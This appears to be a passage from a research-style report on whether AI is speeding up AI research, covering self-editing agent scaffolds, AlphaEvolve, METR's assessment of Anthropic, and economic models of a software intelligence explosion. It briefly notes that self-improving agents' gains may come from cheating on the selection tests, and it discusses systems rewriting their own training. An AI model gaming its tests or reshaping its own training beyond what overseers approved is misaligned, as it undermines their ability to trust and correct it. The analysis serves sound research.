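### The model underneath

The language model's weights stayed fixed in all of these experiments, and switching to another model can improve an agent more than the edits do. On Polyglot, 80 rounds of self-editing raised the score of an agent running on the model o3-mini from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. When Zhang and colleagues ran the original, unedited agent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it scored 32 per cent. Adding the edits raised that score by only 1.3 points.

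Results were much better on SWE-bench, where the evolved scaffold raised the score of a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 19 to 59.5 per cent. The gain from a scaffold depends on what the model does badly without it, and newer models often need less help. Zhang and colleagues suggested that a future system could rewrite its own training program and so change the model too, but they left this out because of the cost.

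AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, has made training its own underlying models slightly cheaper. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how the system works. A person supplies instructions, some starting code and a program that scores the results. Language models propose changes to the code, the scoring program ranks the new versions, and the best go into a database from which the next round starts.

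One of the problems was to find a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve runs on. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the new code sped up this operation by 23 per cent and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. Total training time fell much less because the operation took up only about a twentieth of it, so even making the operation instant would have cut the total by only about 5 per cent. Google Cloud reports that AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovers 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity on average.

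These savings are worth a lot of money to Google, but they contribute only weakly to further improvement. Halving the cost of training would take about 69 successive savings of 1 per cent. Cheaper training also doesn't make the next Gemini better at proposing code unless Google spends the savings on more training or research.

People also remain closely involved. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. AlphaEvolve closed about half the gap in error between a simple probe and the best possible one. But the researchers typically had to design the test, do a small run, work out why results on unseen data lagged behind the score AlphaEvolve was improving, and then start a larger run.

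### What sustained recursion would look like

If these loops were truly recursive, later rounds should gain at least as much as early ones for the same amount of compute, because a better program would be making the edits. The gains should also appear on tasks that nobody had used for selection, since gains on the selection tasks might come from luck, cheating or adaptation to the test.

The published curves mostly fall short of this. Ren and colleagues tested every agent that one ELITE run had accepted. The first accepted change raised the score on SWE-bench Pro from 60 to 81.7 per cent. The next four together added only 5 points, and two of them made the agent worse. Scores rise more slowly as they approach 100 per cent, but that explains only part of the slowdown, because the first change eliminated 54 per cent of the agent's failures and the next four together eliminated only 27 per cent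 of those that remained.

A run by Ren and colleagues kept improving for longer. It started from a better-designed agent and used a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5. The first accepted change added less than 2 points, and the next five added 10. The final agent also gained 8 points on SWE-bench Verified and 6 on Polyglot, which were not used in the search. This result is more encouraging for recursion, but it comes from six accepted changes in a single run, and a fixed editor might have done just as well.

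A convincing experiment would therefore have to compare editors as well as agents. Researchers could take the editors from rounds 0, 50 and 100 of a long run and give each the same starting agent, the same amount of compute and a new set of tasks. If the later editors produced larger gains, the program would have become better at improving agents. The researchers would then need to show that these better editors could produce still better editors.

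Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, propose a two-round experiment on robots for much the same reason. They set two requirements. First, what a system learned from earlier improvements must make its next revision better. Second, the part that makes the revisions must then help to improve itself. None of the robot studies they reviewed had isolated this effect. In the software experiments, the hyperagents that learned to build mathematics graders meet the first requirement on one new task. The ignition test was meant to measure something close to the second, but it gave no clear result.

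Cost has been a major obstacle to clearer results. Srikanth and colleagues say a decisive ignition test would be prohibitively expensive, because it would need many more runs and a full set of outside tests for each final agent. ELITE may make this easier. One of its runs took about five hours and cost around $8, compared with 43 hours and $45 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, so researchers could afford to repeat the comparison many times with a cheap model.

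## How much does AI already speed up AI research?

Programs that rewrite their own scaffolds are still mostly small experiments, but AI companies already use AI throughout their ordinary research. Some attempts to measure the effect give AI systems research tasks and compare the results with human work. Others look at how fast a whole company is progressing and try to estimate how much of any change is due to AI. The two approaches can give very different answers, because a company whose AI does one step 50 times as fast may still have to wait for all the other steps.

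### Tasks with a clear score

Anthropic published several internal results in June 2026. In one test, which the company repeats for every new model, Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

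Claude made the code 52 times as fast, which is different from speeding up research 52-fold. People set the goal and the measure of success in advance, and code that can become 52 times as fast must have been very inefficient to begin with. Google's engineers had much more reason to optimise the code that trains Gemini, and AlphaEvolve's improvement to that code cut total training time by only 1 per cent. The human figure also covers just a few hours of work, so it doesn't show how far a person could get in a month.

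In the safety project where Claude agents designed all the experiments, the agents had to find out whether a weak model could reliably supervise a stronger one. The floor was how well the weak model did on its own, and the ceiling was how well the strong model did after training on correct answers. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap between floor and ceiling, while the agents closed 97 per cent. If the floor had been 60 per cent accuracy and the ceiling 80 per cent, the humans would have reached 64.6 per cent and the agents 79.4 per cent.

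The agents worked a combined 800 hours, about ten times as many as two people each working a 40-hour week, so the comparison doesn't show that they achieved more per hour. But their compute cost only about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour, and a company can run as many agents at once as it has chips for. The more serious limitation is that the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

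Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose the next step in an investigation. The company picked 129 moments from real research sessions between January and March 2026 when a researcher had taken an unproductive direction. It showed each model the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's choice was better than the researcher's. Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026.

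Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is unfair, because it deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. Suppose a researcher chooses well 90 per cent of the time and a model 70 per cent, and their mistakes are unrelated. The model would still choose well 70 per cent of the time when the researcher went wrong, even though its judgement is worse overall. The test is better evidence that newer models have improved on older ones, since they all faced the same moments, but with a sample of 129, chance alone could easily move a score by 8 percentage points in either direction.

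### Questions without a clear score

Work without a fixed measure of success is harder to test. Anthropic has tracked how often Claude succeeds in sessions where its staff use it to write code. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, Claude succeeded 76 per cent of the time in May 2026, up from about 26 per cent six months earlier. In one such case, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible. This took about two hours, and would normally have taken two or three days. A separate Claude judged a session successful if the agent had done what the user wanted without needing correction. This doesn't measure whether the user had picked a problem worth solving.

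Anthropic says that Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue still has large gaps, in engineering as well as research. Kapoor and colleagues describe a trial of open-ended research in which expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents produced.

Agents do worse at open-ended research partly because it has no clear score. An agent speeding up code finds out within minutes whether a change helped, so it can try hundreds of changes and keep the good ones without much insight into why they work. An agent with an open question has to decide for itself whether an experiment tests the idea and when the evidence is strong enough to stop. If it judges badly, nothing in the process corrects it, and it may write up a weak result as a strong one.

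A clear score helps most when many small changes each raise it a little, as in code optimisation, and less when no small variation on a known method raises it and the answer requires a different idea.

If Clark is right that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up and fixing what breaks, agents can already contribute to a large part of it. The tests can't show how large that part is, because nobody knows what share of a lab's progress comes from each kind of work.

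The tests are also becoming less informative as models improve. METR found that Mythos Preview could handle software tasks that take people "at least" 16 hours, but it had too few longer tasks to find the upper limit. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that it had become less confident in its own estimate of the speed-up, partly because models were reaching the top scores on its most concrete tests. By November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) had reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

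### METR inside Anthropic

The most direct evidence about a whole company comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of the company's models for the work. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

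METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests on a single scale. Because the scale includes harder tests, a new model can be compared with its predecessors even when it gets nearly everything right on an old test.

Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's conclusion that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as it had between October 2023 and October 2025.

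The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty within one way of analysing the data. When METR made other reasonable choices, its estimates ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR for the gap between this figure and the 1.9 for Anthropic alone. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate its progress at the time, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case 1.9 might be the better guide to its own research. This spread helps explain why METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 with its overall judgement that the pace had roughly doubled.

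A single large step could also make a trend look steeper. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter dprkay (2026) used Claude to redraw METR's chart in several ways. The chart's recent trend is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. If Anthropic had kept gaining 15 points a year and also released one unusually large model worth an extra 14 points, it would have gained 29 points that year without a lasting change in pace.

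Mythos Preview could have been such a step, since it was much better than the models just before it. dprkay thinks METR's data rule out a step with no acceleration afterwards, but finds that a step followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before fits them well. On this reading, progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, agrees that a single step could explain the scores of the public models alone. The scores of unreleased models, which METR could include, make that explanation much harder to defend.

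The index also covers only well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. The company could be improving its models twice as fast at these tasks but more slowly at work that is harder to define. METR calls the link between the index and wider ability uncertain.

Readers cannot check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic's redactions removed most of the key evidence. The company told METR that it wanted to withhold confidential details that might speed up its competitors. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Publishing it would probably not have settled the question, since METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

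Several other facts affect how much to trust the assessment. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. METR notes that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

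METR did, however, publicly contradict Anthropic. In its public August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied a factor of 1.97, and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration. The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy attaches a threshold to it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that models had already crossed an early-warning threshold in July.

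### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80 per cent of the current increase in the pace of progress. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9 times the earlier pace, and 80 per cent of that is 0.72. With AI as the only change, progress would then be about 1.7 times as fast, which is the figure Lifland and colleagues use in their forecast.

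METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, the usual reason for better models, as the cause of the acceleration, but it was much less sure about the rest of this judgement. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. METR also thought other factors had probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025. The 80 per cent therefore applies to the autumn of 2026, and AI's share over the whole year may have been lower.

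Hiring is one alternative explanation. METR's report quotes 11 Anthropic researchers, and by dprkay's count, two of them brought up hiring and ranked it first or among the top two causes. A third researcher preferred a non-AI factor that the published report redacts. Improvements may also have become easier to find for a while. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) gives the example of reinforcement learning, a new source of progress that would have helped developers even without AI assistance.

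*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) proposes a different cause, which is growth in the compute used to test ideas. METR had ruled out faster growth only in training compute. Tadepalli argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments, since extra ideas are useless if nobody can test them.

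Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

speed of software progress = (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour includes work by people and AI. Suppose the pace of software progress has doubled. If research compute has only kept to its old trend, labour must be 3.5 times as productive, because 3.5^0.55 is about 2. If research compute has instead risen to 1.5 times its old trend, that alone makes progress 1.2 times as fast, and labour needs to be only 2.5 times as productive to account for the rest. Tadepalli concludes that allowing for this above-trend growth in compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

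Whether this contradicts METR depends on what counts as an effect of AI. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI indirectly caused those gains too. But the distinction still matters in practice, because a limit on research compute would remove the part of the acceleration that depends on extra compute, even if AI kept getting better at research. Tadepalli points out that this makes such a limit more attractive to regulators.

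### Why researchers may have sped up more than progress

If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more, because progress also depends on things other than their work. Cotra (2026) estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report.

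The calculation first splits progress into training compute and better software. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. Suppose each had been growing threefold a year, so that effective compute grew ninefold. To go twice as fast, the company must make two years of the old progress, a factor of 81, in one year. Training compute still grows only threefold, so software efficiency has to grow 27-fold. That is three years' worth of the old software progress, since 3 × 3 × 3 = 27.

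If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, making overall progress *k* times as fast requires software progress to become *k* + (*k* − 1)*c*/*s* times as fast, where *c*/*s* is the ratio of compute's old contribution to software's. Doubling the overall pace therefore requires software progress to be 3 times as fast if the two contributed equally, or 2.5 times as fast if compute contributed half as much as software. Cotra puts the figure for a doubling at about 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

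Cotra then splits the inputs to software progress into labour and compute for experiments, and assumes the two matter about equally. This amounts to Greenblatt's formula with both exponents set to a half. If research compute stays on its old trend, the speed of software progress rises with the square root of labour, so making progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour.

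The last adjustment accounts for ideas getting harder to find. When a laboratory goes faster, it also uses up the easy improvements faster. Growth in staff and compute had been enough to sustain the old rate of progress, but the human workforce can't grow much faster than before, so AI's contribution has to keep rising to hold the new pace. Cotra suggests that after several months the necessary speed-up might be about tenfold.

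A tenfold speed-up in this sense is more than a tenfold increase in staff, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. Cotra compares it to researchers doing everything, including thinking and talking, ten times as fast while the outside world moves at its normal speed.

The answer is very sensitive to the estimate of the overall pace, so the table shows the results of the first two steps for several estimates. The calculation assumes that compute and software had contributed equally, that labour and research compute matter equally, and that AI caused the whole speed-up shown in each row.

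| Overall pace | Where the figure comes from | Software progress | Researchers' labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | Low end of METR's judgement | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | METR's estimate with all developers included | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.7 times | The 1.9 figure, counting only AI's 80 per cent | 2.4 times | 5.8 times |
| 2 times | METR's central judgement | 3 times | 9 times |
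| 3 times | High end of METR's judgement | 5 times | 25 times |

METR's own range for the pace of progress therefore allows for anything from a modest to an enormous improvement in researchers' productivity. The estimate also depends on research compute. If compute has grown to twice its old trend, the 9 in the table falls to 4.5.

Cotra notes that the tenfold estimate fits the one from Anthropic's staff, who in October informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times. That is weak support, since EconoTimes reports that the figure came from quick Slack polls, which METR gave limited weight because people had answered without much thought.

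The calculation also doesn't measure what AI can do without people. A tenfold speed-up could come from AI that does most of the routine work while people make nearly all the important decisions. METR judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

### Why people's own estimates mislead

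METR's best-known evidence on self-reports is a trial from early 2025 in which experienced open-source developers worked on real software tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, recalls that the developers thought AI had cut the time they took by about 20 per cent, when it had increased it by about 20 per cent on average.

The measured slowdown is now out of date, because the trial's models were far weaker than today's and some of the developers had little practice using them. METR could not simply repeat the trial, because developers now prefer working with AI so strongly that it has become impractical to compare their work with and without it. But the trial is still a good reason to doubt people's estimates of how much time AI saves them. Waiting for an agent may feel like less work than writing code, even when it takes longer.

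The same doubt applies to Anthropic's surveys. In March 2026, the company asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that if the median answer were literally true, Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having no AI but technical staff who could do four hours of work in every hour without getting tired. The essay considers a speed-up that large very unlikely.

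An earlier survey, in Anthropic's February risk report, had more basic problems. METR (2026) concluded that it provided little evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

Someone who correctly estimates how long a task would take without AI may still overestimate the benefit of using AI for it. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Anthropic gives this as an example of work that would not have happened without AI. No company would have spent four years of an engineer's time on it, so the fixes were presumably worth less than four years of the engineer's other work. If staff count all such work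 as the time a person would have needed, their estimates of the benefit will be much too high.

### What eight times as much code means

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and ignores its quality.

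Kwa estimated how much more productive researchers would be if they produced eight times as much code. He assumed that they spent half their time coding before AI, that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and that AI doesn't help with anything else. In the simplest economic model, a researcher's output is then multiplied by the square root of the increase in code, so eight times as much code makes a researcher about 2.8 times as productive.

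The estimated speed-up of AI research depends little on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as thinking about experiments. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will move their time to the other work, so AI must have made coding more than 20 times as fast for them to produce eight times as much code in the time left. If code is a good substitute, they will spend more time on coding, and AI need only have made it about five times as fast. The two effects nearly cancel, and the estimate stays between 2.75 and 2.91 across a wide range. If code were no substitute at all, researchers would never have written more than twice as much of it, however fast AI made them.

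The more important assumption is that the code is equally good. In METR's 2025 trial, developers using AI wrote an estimated 1.2 to 2.6 times as much code for a task, based on only ten developers. If Anthropic's code is now 1.8 times as long for the same task as before, the real increase is about 4.4 times. After also adjusting for AI helping less with the most important code, Kwa gets a figure of roughly 1.8 to 2.1. Researchers may also produce a lot of code that is barely useful, such as an elaborate display where a simple list would do. Overall, Kwa guesses that coding agents made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive, but other people at METR disagree with the modelling.

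The figures of eight, four and 2.8 can all be consistent with a much smaller effect on progress. By Greenblatt's formula, software progress is 1.8 times as fast when researchers are 2.8 times as productive. If software contributes half of all progress and training compute the other half, overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast. This may be why Anthropic said in April that the effect on its overall pace was "well short of" a doubling, while its staff reported working four times as fast.

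Kwa's estimate for the spring is still well below Cotra's for October. Better models may explain part of the gap. Kwa also left out any help with work other than coding, and if AI had made that work 1.3 times as fast, the figure of 2.8 would have risen to 3.2. The methods differ too. Kwa starts with what researchers produce and has to guess how much of it is useful, while Cotra starts with the models' progress and has to guess what caused it. Cotra's estimate of AI's effect therefore includes any contribution from hiring, research compute or a lucky new method.

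### Data that would settle the matter

The most useful figures would measure algorithmic progress directly. Companies could publish, every few months, how much compute they need to train a model to a fixed level of ability. This would separate the effect of better methods from the effect of bigger training runs. An index of finished models combines the two. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that companies already measure something like this and calls on them to publish it.

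The results of such measurements depend on the size of the training runs, because some methods help large models far more than small ones. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a technique saves about 10 per cent of the compute in a small run but three-quarters of it in a very large one, so tests on small models would miss most of the gain. Comparing a small run from last year with a large run from this year could instead overstate the progress in methods, by counting gains that came from using more compute.

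To find out how much of the progress is due to AI, outsiders would also need quarterly figures for research staff and experiment compute, separate from training compute. If algorithmic progress doubled while both stayed on their old trends, AI would be the most likely explanation. If experiment compute had grown much faster than before, that would support Tadepalli's explanation. Records of how researchers divide their time would help test Kwa's model, since a large shift away from coding would suggest that other work has become the bottleneck.

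A new randomised trial could provide the best evidence of cause and effect. Researchers may refuse to work without AI, so a company could instead compare its latest model with one from a year earlier, assigning similar projects at random to teams using each. Reviewers who did not know which model a team had used could judge what each project had achieved. The trial would have to last for months and include open-ended questions, or it would have the same weakness as tests with a clear score. It would also be expensive, because the company would have to slow some of its researchers down by giving them the older model.

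Similar data from other companies would show whether Anthropic is typical. Some of the necessary numbers already exist, and METR has seen Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress. Anthropic objects that publishing the details could help its rivals. It could reduce that risk by publishing only the change from one quarter to the next, which would show whether progress had accelerated without revealing how much compute Anthropic uses or which methods it has found.

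## Do the gains compound?

METR's measurements suggest that AI has roughly doubled the pace of research at one company. The faster research could produce better AI that speeds up research again, by more each time. Or the remaining improvements could become harder to find so quickly that the extra speed soon disappears. Economists have studied the same problem in farming and chip-making, and in their usual model the outcome depends on one number.

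### The growth model

Let *A* stand for software efficiency, so that when *A* doubles, a company needs half as much compute to reach the same capability. Let *I* stand for research input, the amount of research work going on at a given time. The economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 that technology improves at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = θ*A*^(1−β)*I*^λ

where θ is a constant. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, θ*I*^λ/*A*^β, which is a version of Bostrom's ratio of effort to resistance, but with units.

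The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of *A* halves the growth rate unless research input rises. The exponent λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.6 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work.

While people do all the research, growth stays steady only if *I*^λ rises as fast as *A*^β. If β is 1 and λ is 0.7, a company needs 2.7 times as much research input (*I*) each time *A* doubles.

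Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When efficiency doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers, so *I* rises in proportion to *A*. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden make this assumption in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^λ/*A*^β, or *A*^(λ−β). Each improvement raises the growth rate if λ is larger than β and lowers it if λ is smaller.

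The ratio *r* = λ/β, which economists call the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Gains compound into an explosion when *r* is above 1 and taper off when it is below 1.

In this model, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If β = 1 and *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the last, and an endless series of doublings would take about 7.7 times as long as the first. Growth would have to reach some limit before then. If *r* is instead 0.7, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last, so the tenth takes about 6.5 times as long as the first. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes three months.

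| *r* | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.6 months | 0.9 months | 17 months |
| 1.0 | 3 months | 3 months | 30 months |
| 0.7 | 3.7 months | 19 months | 7.6 years |

Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient. Even in the fizzling case, AI reaches that level in under eight years. A value of *r* below 1 therefore rules out an explosion from software alone but still allows very large gains.

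The ratio *r* determines whether growth speeds up, but not how sharply. If β is 1, an *r* of 1.2 requires a λ of 1.2, so doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace. Extra copies of one model are unlikely to have that effect, though it could happen if better software also made each copy more capable. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, *r* is still 1.2, but each doubling takes 93% as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings would together take about 15 times as long as the first.

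### Estimates of r

The simplest way to estimate *r* is to divide the growth rate of the output by the growth rate of the research input. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho apply this method to the whole United States economy in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). From 1948 to 2014, productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year while research input grew by 5.15 per cent, which gives an *r* of about 0.27.

The data come from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who argued in 2020 that ideas are getting harder to find in fields from farming to computer chips. They estimated the returns to research across the economy at about 0.32. Erdil and colleagues used a more careful statistical model and got about 0.25. If AI research had returns that low, automating it would bring a burst of progress followed by a long slowdown.

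These three figures agree well, but they all rest on the same measurements. Productivity and the number of researchers both rose fairly steadily for decades, and any two steadily rising series will look related. The correlation between these two is 0.974, so 66 years of data help separate λ from β about as much as three independent observations would. Erdil and colleagues could not reject the possibility that λ is zero, which would mean that the measured research had no effect on productivity. They trust the estimate of *r* only if there are other reasons to believe that research drives growth, a claim most people would accept.

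Choosing what to measure is just as difficult. For a chess program, the research input might be the people who work on the best programs, or everyone who works on game-playing software. In a young field, the narrow group can grow much faster than the broad one, which gives a lower *r* for the same progress. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light, but they could not decide how much of the research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs to count. Output can be as uncertain as input. One estimate of China's productivity growth from 1978 to 2004 is 3.6 per cent a year, and another is close to zero.

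For AI software, the estimates are higher. Daniel Eth and Davidson conclude in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that AI software has probably been improving faster than research effort has been growing, which puts *r* above 1. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill are less sure in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Their estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models have ranges that fall on both sides of 1, and they describe the data on inputs and outputs as very imperfect.

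According to *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, both Forethought papers draw heavily on estimates that Tamay Besiroglu (one of Erdil's co-authors) and others published in 2024, so these sources don't independently confirm each other.

Cunningham and colleagues' figures show how much *r* depends on the choice of measurement. Staff at leading companies and the compute available for experiments have each roughly tripled every year. If research input as a whole also triples each year, *r* is the logarithm of the yearly gain in efficiency divided by the logarithm of 3. The table gives *r* for five published estimates of that gain. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

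| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, earlier estimate | 3 times | 1.0 |
| All stages of training | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| All stages, later estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

Almost any view can be supported by choosing the right row from this table. The figure of threefold growth in research input a year is also out of date. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research input is now growing much faster than threefold a year, the same progress implies a lower *r*.

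### The compute limit

The growth model counts research as a single input, but AI researchers also need compute to run experiments. If a company's chips are all busy, a million more AI researchers could propose experiments but not run them. Whether this stops an explosion depends on how well careful thought can replace experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe research output *F* with a standard formula:

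*F* = (γ*K*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)*L*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here *K* is the compute available for experiments, *L* is the labour of people and AI together, and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour can replace compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes *K*^γ*L*^(1−γ), the form that Greenblatt used to estimate AI's effect on the pace of research.

Suppose the weights are equal and σ is 0.5. Then (σ−1)/σ and σ/(σ−1) are both −1, and the formula simplifies to

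*F* = 1/(0.5/*K* + 0.5/*L*)

If *K* and *L* both start at 1, *F* is also 1. With compute held at that level, ten times as much labour raises *F* to 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. As labour grows without limit, the second term shrinks towards zero and *F* approaches 1/0.5, or 2, so adding AI labour can't more than double research output.

The ceiling is very sensitive to σ, as the next table shows for equal weights and fixed compute.

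| Labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.9 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 7.5 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 times | 1.998 | 17 | 32 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 512 | no ceiling | no ceiling |

Any σ below 1 puts a ceiling on research output, so acceleration can't continue forever. But at 0.9 the ceiling is 512 times the original output, which is little reassurance. The claim that labour and compute are "complements", the economists' term for a σ below 1, is therefore of little use for judging the danger without an estimate of σ.

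Whitfill and Wu work out the conditions under which automated research would explode with compute fixed. If σ is above 1, *r* must be above 1, as in the simple model. If σ is exactly 1, only the labour part of research grows with better software, so *r* multiplied by labour's weight must be above 1. With equal weights, *r* must then exceed 2, so the earlier value of 1.2 would no longer produce an explosion. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. This would mean that a human team of constant size would also accelerate without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

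Forethought replies that better algorithms have historically also reduced the compute that experiments need. If a doubling of efficiency lets a company run twice as many experiments and twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, both inputs double. Research output then doubles whatever the value of σ, and the threshold returns to *r* = 1. This argument holds if the experiments that matter stay the same size. If a company always needs to test ideas on something close to its newest model, better algorithms make the model and the experiment more powerful by the same amount, and the number of useful experiments doesn't change.

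Training time is another obstacle. If every new model takes three months to train, improvements that depend on new models cannot arrive every three weeks. Forethought suggests that a company could use better algorithms to shorten its training runs. That would keep the cycle going, but efficiency gains used to shorten a run cannot also be used to make the model more capable.

### Opposite answers from the same data

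Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure σ. They collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how each company's mix of compute and staff responded to prices. Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute. If companies then use more than twice as much compute per employee, they can easily replace one with the other, and σ is above 1. If compute per employee hardly changes, σ is near zero.

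They estimated σ in two ways. Measuring research compute as raw calculation gave 2.58, which means that labour replaces compute easily and a fixed supply of chips would not prevent an explosion. Measuring it as the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its latest models gave −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, at which extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

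The answers differ because the two prices moved in opposite directions. A unit of calculation became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. They would have had no reason to do so if compute were a poor replacement for staff. Over the same years, models grew so fast that an experiment near the size of the latest model became more expensive relative to wages. On this measure, companies spent a growing share on something whose price was rising, as they would if staff could not replace it.

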